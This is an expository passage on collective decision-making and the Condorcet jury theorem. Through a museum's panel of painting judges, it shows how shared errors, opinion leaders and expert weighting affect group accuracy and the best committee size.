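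Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) compared delegation with abstention in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. In each experiment, some participants could delegate their votes to better-informed members of their group, while others could abstain instead. The first experiment was tightly controlled and gave participants signals of known reliability. The second, run online, used a perceptual task and left participants less certain of their own and the experts' accuracy. In both experiments, participants delegated more often than the researchers had expected, and more often than others abstained. Groups that could delegate made less accurate decisions than groups that could abstain, and did worse than if everyone had voted.

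## What shared errors do to a group

Judges who never meet or delegate their votes can still make the same mistake if they have read the same forged certificate, trained under the same teacher or worked in the same bad light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they may share a language, method or hypothesis that shapes how they think.

### A group that never gets past 80%

Suppose each pair of paintings comes with a file of documents, which every judge reads. In 80% of cases the file is sound, and each judge is right with probability 0.7. In the other 20% a forger has tampered with it, and each judge is right with probability 0.2. The judges never talk to each other, and for any given file they err independently.

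A judge's average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as in the earlier examples. But the errors are no longer independent overall. A judge is wrong 40% of the time, but if the museum learns that one judge was wrong about a pair, the chance that another was also wrong rises to 50%, because the file is then more likely to be a forgery.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the error correlation of interchangeable judges as the variance of their competence from case to case, divided by p(1 − p), where *p* is their average competence. Here competence is 0.1 above average in 80% of cases and 0.4 below it in 20%, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.04. Since p(1 − p) is 0.24, the correlation is 1/6.

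| Judges | Accuracy with sound files | Accuracy with tampered files | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of independent judges at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 10.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 2.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| 41 | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 79.7% | 90.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80.0% | 97.9% |

With three judges, the forgeries happen to make no difference to the group's accuracy, but with 41 they lower it by more than ten percentage points. Condorcet's theorem still applies within each kind of case, so a larger group is more reliably right about the untampered files and more reliably wrong about the tampered ones. Aksu proves the general result that, as the number of judges grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each judge's competence is below one half, assuming competence is never exactly one half.

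An expert who is right 90% of the time is therefore more accurate than this group at any size, whereas 41 independent judges were enough to outperform the same expert.

### When the evidence misleads the expert too

That comparison depends on where the 90% figure comes from. If the museum tested the expert on a representative mix of files, the expert must get at least half of the tampered ones right, because a perfect record on the sound files contributes only 80 of the 90 percentage points.

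But the museum may have tested the expert only on cases it had already settled, and most of those may have had untampered files. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time with untampered files and, like everyone else, only 20% of the time with tampered ones. If 80% of all files are untampered, the expert's overall accuracy is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 76%. A majority of 15 ordinary judges does slightly better, at 76.1%.

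A very large group is right about every sound file and wrong about every tampered one. So the expert beats it only if the tampered cases the expert gets right outnumber the sound cases the expert gets wrong. If the expert's accuracy is *a* with sound files and *b* with tampered ones, the condition is

0.2 × b > 0.8 × (1 − a)

An expert who is right about 95% of the untampered files needs to be right about more than 20% of the tampered ones. An expert who ignores the file and tests the pigments would probably manage that, but one who just reads the same file more carefully than everybody else might not.

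### Juries that share one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that nearly all real juries are like the judges with the file, because jurors see the same evidence in court and the law usually forbids them to use anything else. Condorcet's theorem would fit a jury whose members had each viewed the crime scene from a different angle and so had separate evidence.

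In their model, the truth influences the votes only through the evidence. The votes are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. An outside observer who knew that the defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. With the museum's figures, after ten wrong votes the eleventh judge has an almost exactly 80% chance of being wrong, instead of the usual 40%.

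Dietrich and List also define competence differently, as the probability that a juror agrees with an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. They assume this probability is above one half for every possible body of evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the ideal observer may vote to convict, and a competent juror will probably do the same.

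As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The museum's file is an example of this model. The judges follow the file 70% of the time when it is sound and 80% of the time when a forger has worked on it.

The model also limits how strongly a unanimous verdict can support guilt. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. Each juror's vote is then right 66% of the time. If twelve such jurors were independent, their unanimous vote to convict would make guilt 99.97% likely. With shared evidence, it makes guilt 90.0% likely, and adding more jurors cannot raise the figure above 90%. If a court required 95% certainty, even ten million unanimous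 jurors would not be enough to convict, as Dietrich and List conclude.

So the museum may gain more from one new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory test, than from another forty people reading the file.

### Independence against competence

Applying Condorcet's theorem separately to each kind of case does not rescue it, as the museum's example shows. Across all files, each judge is right with probability 0.6, which meets the theorem's competence condition, but the judges' votes are not independent. Their votes are independent among the tampered files alone, where each judge is right with probability only 0.2. Franz Dietrich described this conflict between competence and independence in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards it as a feature of nearly all realistic decisions. Independence is plausible only when all the common causes are held fixed, and some combinations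 of those causes will almost inevitably mislead the judges.

Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proposed a revised theorem in 2013 that avoids the problem. It assumes that votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, but it lets competence vary with those causes. It also assumes that competence is at least as likely to be a given distance above one half as the same distance below it, so 0.7 is at least as likely as 0.3. Group accuracy then never falls as judges join, and it approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither option. This limit is below 1 unless the judges are competent in all circumstances.

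If a quarter of the pairs are tricky, and each judge gets 70% of the ordinary pairs and 30% of the tricky ones right, the majority's accuracy approaches 75% as the group grows. The theorem therefore supports the claim that larger groups do better, but it doesn't imply that very large ones are infallible.

Average competence above one half is not enough for even the modest claim. Suppose the judges are right 95% of the time in the easiest 40% of cases and 45% of the time in the rest. A single judge is right 65% of the time, but a very large majority is right only about the easy cases, or 40% of the time. Anyone picked from this group would do better than the whole group. The condition rules this out, because competence is 0.45 in most cases and never 0.55. (It is stricter than it needs to be, since the example with the forged files also fails it, although that group's accuracy rises with every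 added pair.)

### Averaging numerical estimates

Shared errors also limit groups that estimate a quantity. Suppose the museum wants to know when a picture was painted and averages the judges' estimates. Each judge's error is zero on average, with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ.

The variance of the sum of *n* errors consists of *n* variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

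Var = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. In Aksu's example, a committee of a thousand with an error correlation of 0.1 is about as precise as ten independent members. With a correlation of 1/6, 41 judges are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above six.

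The average of an infinite crowd still has a variance of ρσ². So if an expert's errors are also zero on average and have variance τ², the expert beats a crowd of any size when

τ² < ρσ²

or, in terms of typical errors, when τ/σ is below √ρ. If each judge's date is typically wrong by 20 years and the correlation is 0.25, the crowd's typical error can never fall below 10 years, and an expert who is typically wrong by 9 years will always do better.

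When the expert is slightly worse than the crowd's limit, matching the expert takes (1 − ρ)σ²/(τ² − ρσ²) judges. Seven of these judges match an expert with a typical error of 12 years, and 30 match one with a typical error of 10.5 years. If the judges were independent, four would be enough in either case.

The museum can use both the expert and the crowd. If each has a typical error of 10 years and their errors are unrelated, the average of their two estimates has a typical error of about 7 years. A bias that affects every judge in every case is harder to deal with. If all the judges date paintings 10 years too early, their average will also be 10 years too early, however many judges there are.

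### Crowd error and diversity

For numerical estimates, there is an exact relation between a crowd's error and how much its members disagree. Let *t* be the true value, x₁ to xₙ the estimates and *c* their average. Each judge's error, xᵢ − t, is the sum of (xᵢ − c) and (c − t). Squaring this sum and averaging over the judges removes the cross term, because the differences from the average add up to zero. What remains is

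(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates (their variance around their own average). This identity is often called the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose a picture dates from 1650 and three judges say 1630, 1660 and 1690. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their average estimate is 1660, and the diversity of their estimates is 600. The crowd's squared error is therefore 700 − 600 = 100, an error of ten years.

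The crowd's squared error is therefore never greater than the average squared error of its members. But adding diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate, because a new member can raise both diversity and the average individual error. If a fourth judge says 1750, diversity more than triples, to 1,969, but the average individual error rises even more, to 3,025, and the crowd is now wrong by about 32 years. The identity also does not imply that a crowd will beat an expert. The judge who said 1660 did exactly as well as the original group of three, and an expert who said 1655 would have beaten it.

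The identity gives the same limit as the effective number. Over many cases, the average individual squared error is σ² and the diversity of a very large crowd is (1 − ρ)σ², so the crowd's average squared error is the difference, ρσ². Correlation harms the crowd because it reduces the disagreement that averaging can remove.

### Groups with the same correlation and different accuracy

The effective number describes how precise an average is, but it is a poor guide to how often a majority is right. At a correlation of 1/6, the effective number for the judges with the forged files never exceeds six. A majority of seven independent judges, each right 60% of the time, is right only 71% of the time, yet a majority of a large group of judges with the forged files is right 80% of the time.

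The same average competence and correlation can also lead to a much worse result. If each judge is right 80% of the time in half of all cases and 40% of the time in the other half, the average is again 0.6 and the correlation 1/6, but the majority of a large group is right only about half the time.

The voters in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* can have these same two values. The paper models an electorate with a few committed leaders, for example three who support the correct option and two who support the wrong one. The other voters know nothing at first, and each repeatedly meets a random person and copies that person's current opinion. In the long run each voter is right 60% of the time, and the paper's formula gives a correlation of 1/6. As the electorate grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 68.75%. If the voters copied only the leaders, each would still be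 right 60% of the time, but independently, and the majority of a large electorate would almost never be wrong.

Accuracy falls further when voters sometimes do the opposite of what they hear. If they do so one time in ten, an individual voter in an electorate of 501 is right only 50.4% of the time, and as the electorate grows, the accuracy of both the individual voter and the majority approaches 50%.

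The paper also simulates 501 voters with about eight contacts each. Networks with a few very well-connected people produce higher correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks. In ring-shaped networks, where people interact only with those nearby, correlations are lower and majorities are more accurate. These simulations are good evidence about the effect of copying, but not about discussion in general, because the voters in the model have no evidence of their own to share.

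A single influential person can cap a group's accuracy. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each judge copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is as competent as the others, the correlation between any two votes is π².

If everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.6, the expected share of correct votes when the leader is wrong is 0.6 × (1 − π), where π is the probability that a judge copies the leader. This share falls below one half once π exceeds 1/6, and a large group is then right only when the leader is. If the judges copy the leader a fifth of the time, the correlation between their votes is only 0.04, which corresponds to as many as 25 effective judges. Twenty-five independent judges would be right 84.6% of the time, but a very large group of these copiers is right only 60% of the time. If they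 copied the museum's expert instead, a large group would be right 90% of the time, the same as the expert alone.

### Small power, large effect

Kalai's theorem guarantees that a large group of independent judges is accurate if no judge has much power and the rule treats both options alike. The guarantee does not hold when judges share errors. In a very large group of judges with the forged files, each judge is almost never pivotal, but the majority is still wrong a fifth of the time.

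Häggström and colleagues found a different quantity that does guarantee accuracy. They define a judge's effect as the probability that the group is right when that judge is right, minus the probability that it is right when that judge is wrong. This equals the judge's probability of being pivotal if the judges are independent, but the two can differ widely if they are not. Three judges who all vote according to the same coin toss are never pivotal, but each has an effect of 1. An observer without a vote is never pivotal either, but has a large effect if the committee usually adopts the observer's opinion.

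If every judge has competence *p* above one half and an effect of at most δ, the error rate under any weighted majority rule is at most

δ × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)

Under simple majority rule, a wrong decision requires the share of correct votes to fall from its average of *p* to below one half. Wrong votes are therefore more common than average when the group errs, so if each vote is only weakly linked to the outcome, wrong decisions must be rare. At a competence of 0.6, the group's error rate is at most 2.4 times δ, so if no judge's effect is above 0.01, the group errs at most 2.4% of the time, whatever the pattern of dependence. This guarantee holds only for weighted majority rules, which is why nine judges voting in three groups could be wrong every time.

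In a very large group with the forged files, the majority is right in 93% of the cases where a given judge is right and in 60% of the cases where that judge is wrong. Each judge's effect is therefore 1/3, however many more judges join. This is another gap in Georgiou's argument for dispersed power, which assumes independent judges but measures only how the voting rule distributes power. Dividing the vote among thousands of people does not reduce the error caused by a forged certificate they have all read.

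### When disagreement helps and unanimity is a warning

Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one judge tends to be right when another is wrong. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three judges is certain to be wrong in each case, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with a fairly high probability, say 0.9. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right whenever the other two are both right, which happens 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

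At least one of the three members of this group is always mistaken, so a unanimous vote is always wrong. The museum could therefore raise accuracy to 82% by following the majority after a 2–1 split and choosing the other painting after a 3–0 vote.

Negative correlation can help even more. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority of the members, a different one each time, is right in every case. With 41 judges, each would be right only 51.2% of the time. Large groups cannot have strongly negative correlations, though, because the variance of an average can't be less than zero. This means that ρ is at least −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three judges and −0.025 for 41.

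Unanimity can be a bad sign even when errors are positively correlated. The judges with the forged files are more consistent when they are wrong, since 80% of them follow a tampered file and only 70% follow a sound one. If six of them agree, they have a 64% chance of being right, compared with 92% for six independent judges who agree and are each right 60% of the time. If eleven agree, they are more likely to be wrong than right. In a very large group, a 70–30 split would mean that the majority was right and an 80–20 split that it was wrong, so a museum that knew these figures could get every case right. But if the judges also followed tampered files 70% of the time, both kinds of file would produce a 70–30 split, and no way of counting the votes could be right in more than 80% of cases.

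In *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, Lundberg describes three judges who are each right half the time, but whose votes are related so that the correct option always gets an odd number of votes. Choosing the option with an odd number of votes therefore gives the right answer every time, while simple majority rule is right only a quarter of the time. Lundberg admits that there is no obvious way to create such a pattern on purpose.

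Lundberg proves that if a group with an expert in it takes full account of how its members' errors are related, it chooses the wrong option no more often than its best member would. Lundberg also proves that under a simple majority vote, which ignores this relation, enough weaker members with correlated errors can always make the group less accurate than the expert alone.

Log-odds weights do not prevent this, because they too assume independence. Suppose six judges, each right 60% of the time, trained under the same teacher and always agree. Their combined weight of 2.433 exceeds the expert's 2.197, so they decide every case and the group is right 60% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping judges whose votes are correlated into blocs and weighting each bloc by its competence, as if it were one judge. The six then have a combined weight of 0.405, so the expert decides and the group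 is right 90% of the time.

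## Finding the expert and choosing how many judges to keep

Letting the expert decide, or giving the expert's vote extra weight, helps only if the museum knows who the expert is. Suppose it has eleven independent judges, one who is right 90% of the time and ten who are right 60% of the time. If the expert decides alone, the group is right 90.0% of the time. Weighting each vote by the judge's log-odds of being right raises this to 90.6%, because the group then overrules the expert when at least eight of the other ten disagree. Simple majority rule is right only 81.4% of the time, but it is the only one of the three methods that doesn't require knowing who the expert is.

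If the museum lets the wrong person decide alone, accuracy drops to 60%. When it picks the right person with probability q, the decision is right with probability 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q). This is higher than 81.4% only if q is above about 0.71.

The museum can reduce the risk by giving its chosen judge extra votes instead of the whole decision.

| Votes for the chosen judge | Accuracy if the choice is right | Accuracy if the choice is wrong | Probability of a right choice needed to beat simple majority |
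|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.71 |
| 5.4 (log-odds weight) | 90.6% | 68.3% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 76.4% | 0.40 |

If the museum has an even chance of identifying the expert, giving the judge it chooses three votes makes the group right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than a simple majority. Letting that judge decide alone gives only 75%. The risk of choosing the wrong judge is a better reason to consult many moderate judges than Georgiou's argument from voting power, but it weakens as the museum learns more about its judges.

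### Track records

The most direct way to find the expert is to test every judge on pairs whose answers the museum already knows. Ten pairs are too few, because any of the ten weaker judges may get lucky, and in 38% of these tests at least one of them gets nine or ten pairs right. If the museum settles ties by lot, the expert comes out on top only 71% of the time. The top scorer's later judgements are then right 81.2% of the time, no better than a simple majority vote without a test. With twenty pairs, the expert comes out on top 92% of the time, and the top scorer's later judgements are right 87.6% of the time.

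The judge with the best record in a group also tends to be less able than that record suggests. If all eleven judges had a competence of 0.6, the best score on ten pairs would still average 8.3. The museum can check for this by testing the top scorer again on new pairs, since luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second. A second test doesn't help if the known cases are easier than the ones the museum will face, for example because none of the test files contain forgeries.

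*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) compares ways of turning test records into weights. The obvious way puts each judge's share of right answers into the log-odds formula. This can fail badly with short records, because a judge who gets ten out of ten receives an infinite weight. A more cautious rule uses the observed edge as the weight, so nine out of ten gives 0.4 and six out of ten gives 0.1. But an edge can never exceed one half, so this rule gives an outstanding expert too little weight. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time would get about five times the weight of a judge who is right 60% of the time, when the best weight is 17 times as large.

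Their third rule starts from an assumption about how competence is distributed. If every competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and a judge gets *k* out of *m* test cases right, the weight is

ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1))

A judge who was right ten times out of ten then gets a weight of 2.4, and one who was right nine times out of ten gets 1.6. If the assumption about the distribution is correct, no other way of using the records is more accurate on average.

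In simulations with five judges whose competences really were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the third rule did best at every length of record. The log-odds formula needed about 60 test cases per judge to overtake weighting by the observed edge. In another simulation, Berend and Kontorovich chose competences that made weighting by edge lose as much accuracy as possible, and the log-odds formula led from about 13 cases onwards.

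They also limit the risk that an unrepresentative record will mislead the museum. Before using the log-odds formula, the museum checks that the judges' records are good enough to suggest a low error rate. The probability that the records pass this check and the group then decides wrongly is at most the sum of 1/√m over all the judges, where m is the number of cases each judge was tested on. To lower this limit to 10% for five judges, the museum would have to test each one on 2,500 cases. So many are needed because the limit holds whatever the judges' true competences are. In practice far fewer cases are usually enough, as the example with twenty pairs shows.

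### Agreement with the majority

Often nobody learns the right answers. In 1983 Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld suggested treating each past majority decision as if it were correct and rating judges by how often they agreed with it. This method requires only a record of votes.

In the group of eleven, the expert would agree with the majority 79% of the time and each of the others 65% of the time, so a long enough record would identify the expert. But the ratings are too close together, so the expert gets about 2.2 times the weight of another judge instead of 5.4 times. The group is then right 88.9% of the time, which is much better than simple majority rule but not quite as good as the expert alone.

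The ratings can be worse when the record is short and the majority is often wrong. In an example from *Beyond Condorcet*, by Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, five judges vote on ten issues and one of them is right every time. The majority is wrong on four issues, so this judge is rated only 0.6, while a judge with a true competence of 0.54 is rated 0.8.

Baharad and colleagues improve the ratings by repeating the procedure. They use the first ratings to calculate the probability that each option was correct on each past issue. They then rerate each judge as the average probability that the judge's votes were correct, and repeat both steps until the ratings stop changing. In their example, this identifies the correct option on all ten issues and raises the best judge's rating to 0.91.

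They also simulated large groups with competences spread evenly from 0 to 1, where simple majority rule is right about 70% of the time. With records of ten issues, the original ratings raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and repetition added another 3. With 100 issues, the gains were 21 and 4 points, bringing accuracy to 94%.

Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the mirror image of the judges' true competences, in which a judge at 0.9 becomes a judge at 0.1 and every correct answer becomes a wrong one. The two sets always explain the votes equally well, so Baharad and colleagues choose between them by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If the judges are wrong about as often as they are right, this assumption barely favours the true set, and a small error in the estimates can make the method choose the mirror image and get every issue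 wrong. When the simulated competences ranged from 0.1 to 1 instead, this problem nearly disappeared, and groups of 500 with long records were almost always right.

Shared errors are a harder problem. Suppose six of the ten weaker judges trained under the same teacher and always agree with each other. They form a majority of the eleven, so they always match the majority and the museum rates them as infallible. The expert agrees with them only 58% of the time and is rated below average. Repeating the procedure doesn't change these ratings, because the six already have infinite weight.

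Agreement also makes judges on small panels look better than they are. Libby and Glass (2010), in *The Calculus of Committee Composition*, used agreement with the majority to estimate that World Boxing Association judges were 95% accurate in 2006. Each bout had three judges, and three people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 75% of the time. If the boxing judges erred independently, 95% agreement would imply a competence of about 0.95. But all three watch the same fight, and if they all misjudge it in the same way, the method counts three wrong verdicts as correct.

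### Ratings by other people

The museum could also ask somebody who knows the judges to rate them. Scientific conferences do something similar when they appoint senior researchers to decide how much weight each reviewer's opinion deserves. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, model raters who are themselves fallible. A rater with competence *r* rates a judge with competence *p* by the probability that the two would agree:

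rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(r − ½)(p − ½)

A rater at 0.6 would therefore rate the museum's expert at 0.58 and the other judges at 0.52. The expert's rating is much too low, but the group's decision depends only on the relative sizes of the resulting weights. The expert's weight is about four times that of another judge, so the group follows the expert unless at least eight of the other ten disagree. This is the best possible rule, and it makes the group right 90.6% of the time. Any rater who is better than chance leads to the same rule in this example.

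Abramowitz and colleagues give an example in which a mediocre rater comes close to the best rule. Five judges have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the best rule is to let the last judge decide alone. A rater with a competence of 0.6 gives that judge slightly less weight than the other four combined. The group is then right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the best rule and 82% under simple majority rule. To produce the best rule, the rater would need a competence above 0.962, which is higher than any judge's.

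A rater with a competence of 0.4, which is worse than chance, would give all five judges negative weights, and the group would be right only about 10% of the time. The museum can limit the damage by not allowing negative weights, but it then loses the information that a judge who is usually wrong could provide.

The model also assumes that raters know a lot about the judges. They may know the judges professionally, or they may have compared many of the judges' votes with their own. In the second case, a rater with accuracy 0.6 would agree with the expert on 58% of cases and with another judge on 52%. On a test with known answers, the expert would score 90% and the other judge 60%. The museum would therefore need roughly 30 times as many cases to identify the expert from agreement with a rater as reliably as from a test.

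If the rater comes from the group, the group also loses a vote. Abramowitz and colleagues simulated groups of five and eleven people with unknown competences and randomly assigned some of them to rate instead of vote. When competences were spread evenly over a range that included values below one half, having one rater usually made the group less accurate than simple majority rule. One rater helped when everyone was better than chance and high competence was rare. Adding more raters seldom helped further, which suggests that conferences may gain little from several layers of senior reviewers.

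However, several raters can correct one another's errors. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, prove that averaging the raters' weights gives every judge the best weight if the geometric mean of their estimates of each judge's odds is correct, even if no individual rater is right about any judge. For example, if one rater puts the museum expert's odds at 3 and another puts them at 27, the geometric mean is 9, which is correct. In simulations with ten raters, giving each the same total number of points to distribute reduced accuracy very little, while ruling out negative weights reduced it more.

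Judges can also rate each other. In another proposal by Grofman and Feld, a judge's score depends on the ratings he or she receives, and ratings from judges with high scores count for more. The museum would recalculate the scores until they stopped changing, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages. This method needs no past cases, but friends can exploit it. If the six students of one teacher give all their points to each other and the other judges give them even a few, the six eventually receive all the weight.

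### When only the ranking is known

Tests and ratings may rank judges without showing how much better one is than another. Berend and Sapir (2002), in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II*, study a museum that knows the ranking of its judges and the distribution from which their competences are drawn, but not the competences themselves. All the judges are better than chance. In some distributions most judges are only barely better than chance and experts are rare, while in others most are very good. The table gives the probability that each rule is the best for five judges.

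| Average competence | Expert rule is best | Simple majority rule is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 74% | under 1% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.875 | 2% | 13% |
| 0.95 | under 1% | 40% |

When most judges are weak, the best one is likely to outweigh all the others combined, which makes the expert rule optimal. Judges' weights are more often close enough for simple majority rule to be optimal when most of them are good. Both rules are again less likely to be optimal in larger groups, but the probability falls much faster for simple majority rule. Berend and Sapir therefore conclude that the expert rule is far more likely than majority rule to be optimal in large groups.

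That doesn't mean the museum should use it. Suppose competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.75. The top-ranked of *n* judges then has an average competence of ½ + n/(2(n + 1)), while a majority vote of all *n* is as accurate on average as a majority vote of *n* judges who each have a competence of 0.75.

| Number of judges | Top-ranked judge alone | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
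| 5 | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 15 | 96.9% | 98.3% |

With nine or more judges, simple majority rule is more accurate on average than the top-ranked judge, even though it is almost never the best rule. If experts are rarer, the museum has more reason to rely on one. With the distribution in the first row of the earlier table, where the average competence is 0.6, the top-ranked judge is more accurate than the majority until the group has more than a hundred members.

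### Trading quality for quantity

A museum that can rank its judges can also keep the best few and give each of them one vote. As it keeps more judges, their average competence falls, a trade-off that Karotkin and Paroush analyse. A committee of three is as accurate as a single judge with a competence of 0.9 if its members have a competence of 0.80. A committee of five needs 0.75, one of seven needs 0.72 and one of nine needs 0.70. Competence can therefore fall by 0.10 without reducing accuracy when the committee grows from one member to three, but by only about 0.02 when it grows from seven to nine.

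*The doctrinal paradox* (2018), a study of verdicts that depend on more than one premise, compares committees of 3, 7 and 11 members with competences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. It finds that competence matters much more than size over this range, and reports that Karotkin and Paroush reached the same conclusion for single-premise decisions.

Keeping a few judges can be worse than keeping either one or all of them, as it was when the museum gave its expert two or four weaker colleagues with equal votes. Karotkin proves in *Inferiority of restricted majority decision rules* that in every group, some committee of this kind is the worst of all the weighted majority rules, presumably leaving out rules that give weaker judges more weight than stronger ones. In the group of eleven, the worst is the committee of five, which is right only 78.6% of the time because it has enough weak judges to outvote the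 expert but too few to be reliable on their own.

The result is different when competence declines gradually. Suppose nine judges have competences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1. The best judge is right 90% of the time, a majority of the best three 90.2%, a majority of the best five 85.0%, and a majority of all nine 50%.

Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) study this pattern in large populations in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*. They prove that if competences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the most accurate group contains between about 17% and 50% of the population, apart from a small correction that doesn't grow with the population. Their simulations suggest a figure close to a quarter.

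The proof compares the best *k* judges with the best *k* + 2. As before, the two newcomers help if the product of their odds is greater than the odds that a one-vote majority is right. In a population of *n*, the newcomers' odds are each about (n − k)/k. Revel and colleagues show that the odds for a one-vote majority are at most about 4n/k. Adding two judges therefore helps whenever

((n − k)/k)² > 4n/k

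which is true as long as *k* is below (3 − 2√2)n, or about 17% of the population. The upper limit is easier to see, because anyone outside the better half is wrong more often than right.

In a large population, the most accurate group is large even though the best judge is almost infallible. If 99 judges have probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.01 of being right, the best one errs once in a hundred cases. A majority of the best 25 errs less than once in 100,000 cases, because at least 13 good judges must be wrong together. But the best five are already right 99.98% of the time, so a museum that had to pay its judges would keep far fewer than a quarter of the population.

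The result holds even without nearly perfect judges. If no judge's competence exceeds 0.9, adding two judges above 0.75 always helps, because two judges at 0.75 who agree are as reliable as one at 0.9. When competences are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, nearly a fifth of the population is above 0.75, so the best group is at least that large.

Revel and colleagues also ask when the single best judge beats a vote of the whole population. If average competence is one half or less, the best judge wins easily, since the population does no better than a coin toss. If the average is higher, the best judge can still win in a large population, provided the average edge over one half is small and enough people have competences close to 1. When competences are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, the best judge wins if the average edge is below about 0.41 × √(ln n/n), and the whole population wins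 if it is above about 0.71 × √(ln n/n).

For 10,000 people, these limits correspond to average competences of 51.2% and 52.1%. The best judge errs about once in 10,000 cases, and a vote of the whole population is equally accurate when average competence is about 51.5%. In a large population, even a nearly perfect best judge can therefore be less accurate than a vote of everyone if the average person is only two or three points better than chance.

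### Difficult cases and fees

These calculations assume that a judge's competence is the same in every case. A mixture of easy and difficult cases can favour a moderate group size even when all the judges are equally good. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time in the easy cases, which make up 60% of the total, and 45% of the time in the difficult ones. One judge is then right 66% of the time. A majority vote of eleven judges is right 74% of the time, but with 101 judges accuracy falls back to about 66%. The first few extra judges greatly improve accuracy in the easy cases, but further judges add little there and keep reducing accuracy in the difficult ones. A paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) reports that moderately sized random groups can beat both individuals and larger groups for this reason, and that such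 situations occur in medical, financial and political decisions.

Fees also limit the size of a panel. Libby and Glass add the judges' fees to the expected cost of a wrong decision and look for the panel with the lowest total. If an error costs 55 times as much as a judge, the best panel has five members when each is right 65% of the time and seven when each is right 70% of the time. Better judges can justify a larger panel because each additional pair prevents more errors. When each judge is right 90% of the time, the best size falls to three because few errors are left to prevent.

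By the same calculation, seven judges with accuracy 0.7 cost 7 fees plus an expected 6.9 for errors, or 13.9 in total. If an expert with accuracy 0.9 decided alone, errors would cost an expected 5.5 fees, so the museum could pay the expert up to 8.4 times the ordinary fee and still save money. If the museum doesn't know these figures exactly, choosing too many judges may be safer than choosing too few. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, study committees whose members decide whether to pay for information, and prove that any committee larger than the best size does better than one with two members fewer than the best size.

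### Dividing the training time

The museum may be able to train its judges as well as select them. As shown earlier, when three judges share a fixed amount of training time and that time is short, they must learn more than twice as fast as a single judge to do better. Arrhenius and Markström find that seven judges must learn more than three times as fast, and eleven more than four times as fast.

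Total voting power explains these numbers. Near a competence of one half, group accuracy rises by 2.71 points when eleven judges each improve by one point, but each judge has only an eleventh of the training time. Each must therefore learn 11/2.71, or about 4.1, times as fast for the group to match a single judge who gets all the training time.

If the museum instead faces a deadline and can train everybody for the whole period, the group does better unless the single judge learns much faster than its members. When time is short, the single judge must improve more than 1.5 times as fast as the members of a group of three to stay ahead, or more than 2.2 times as fast as the members of a group of seven.

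The best number of judges also depends on how much training can improve each one. If judges can eventually become perfect, a large enough budget makes one judge as good as any group. But if training can't raise anyone's competence above two thirds, one judge reaches at most 66.7% accuracy, while three fully trained judges reach 74.1% by majority vote. If everyone improves at the same steady rate up to that limit, the three overtake the single judge once the budget is about twice the amount needed to train one judge fully.

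## What experiments with people show

So far we have assumed that the museum's expert is right 90% of the time. Researchers who compare a real group with its best member first have to identify that member. If they pick whoever scored highest on the same questions the group answered, that person's score reflects luck as well as skill, and nobody could have known beforehand whom to pick. If they pick whoever did best on earlier questions, they are choosing as a museum has to, from past results. A group that loses to the top scorer may still beat the person a museum would have chosen in advance.

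### Examinations and general knowledge

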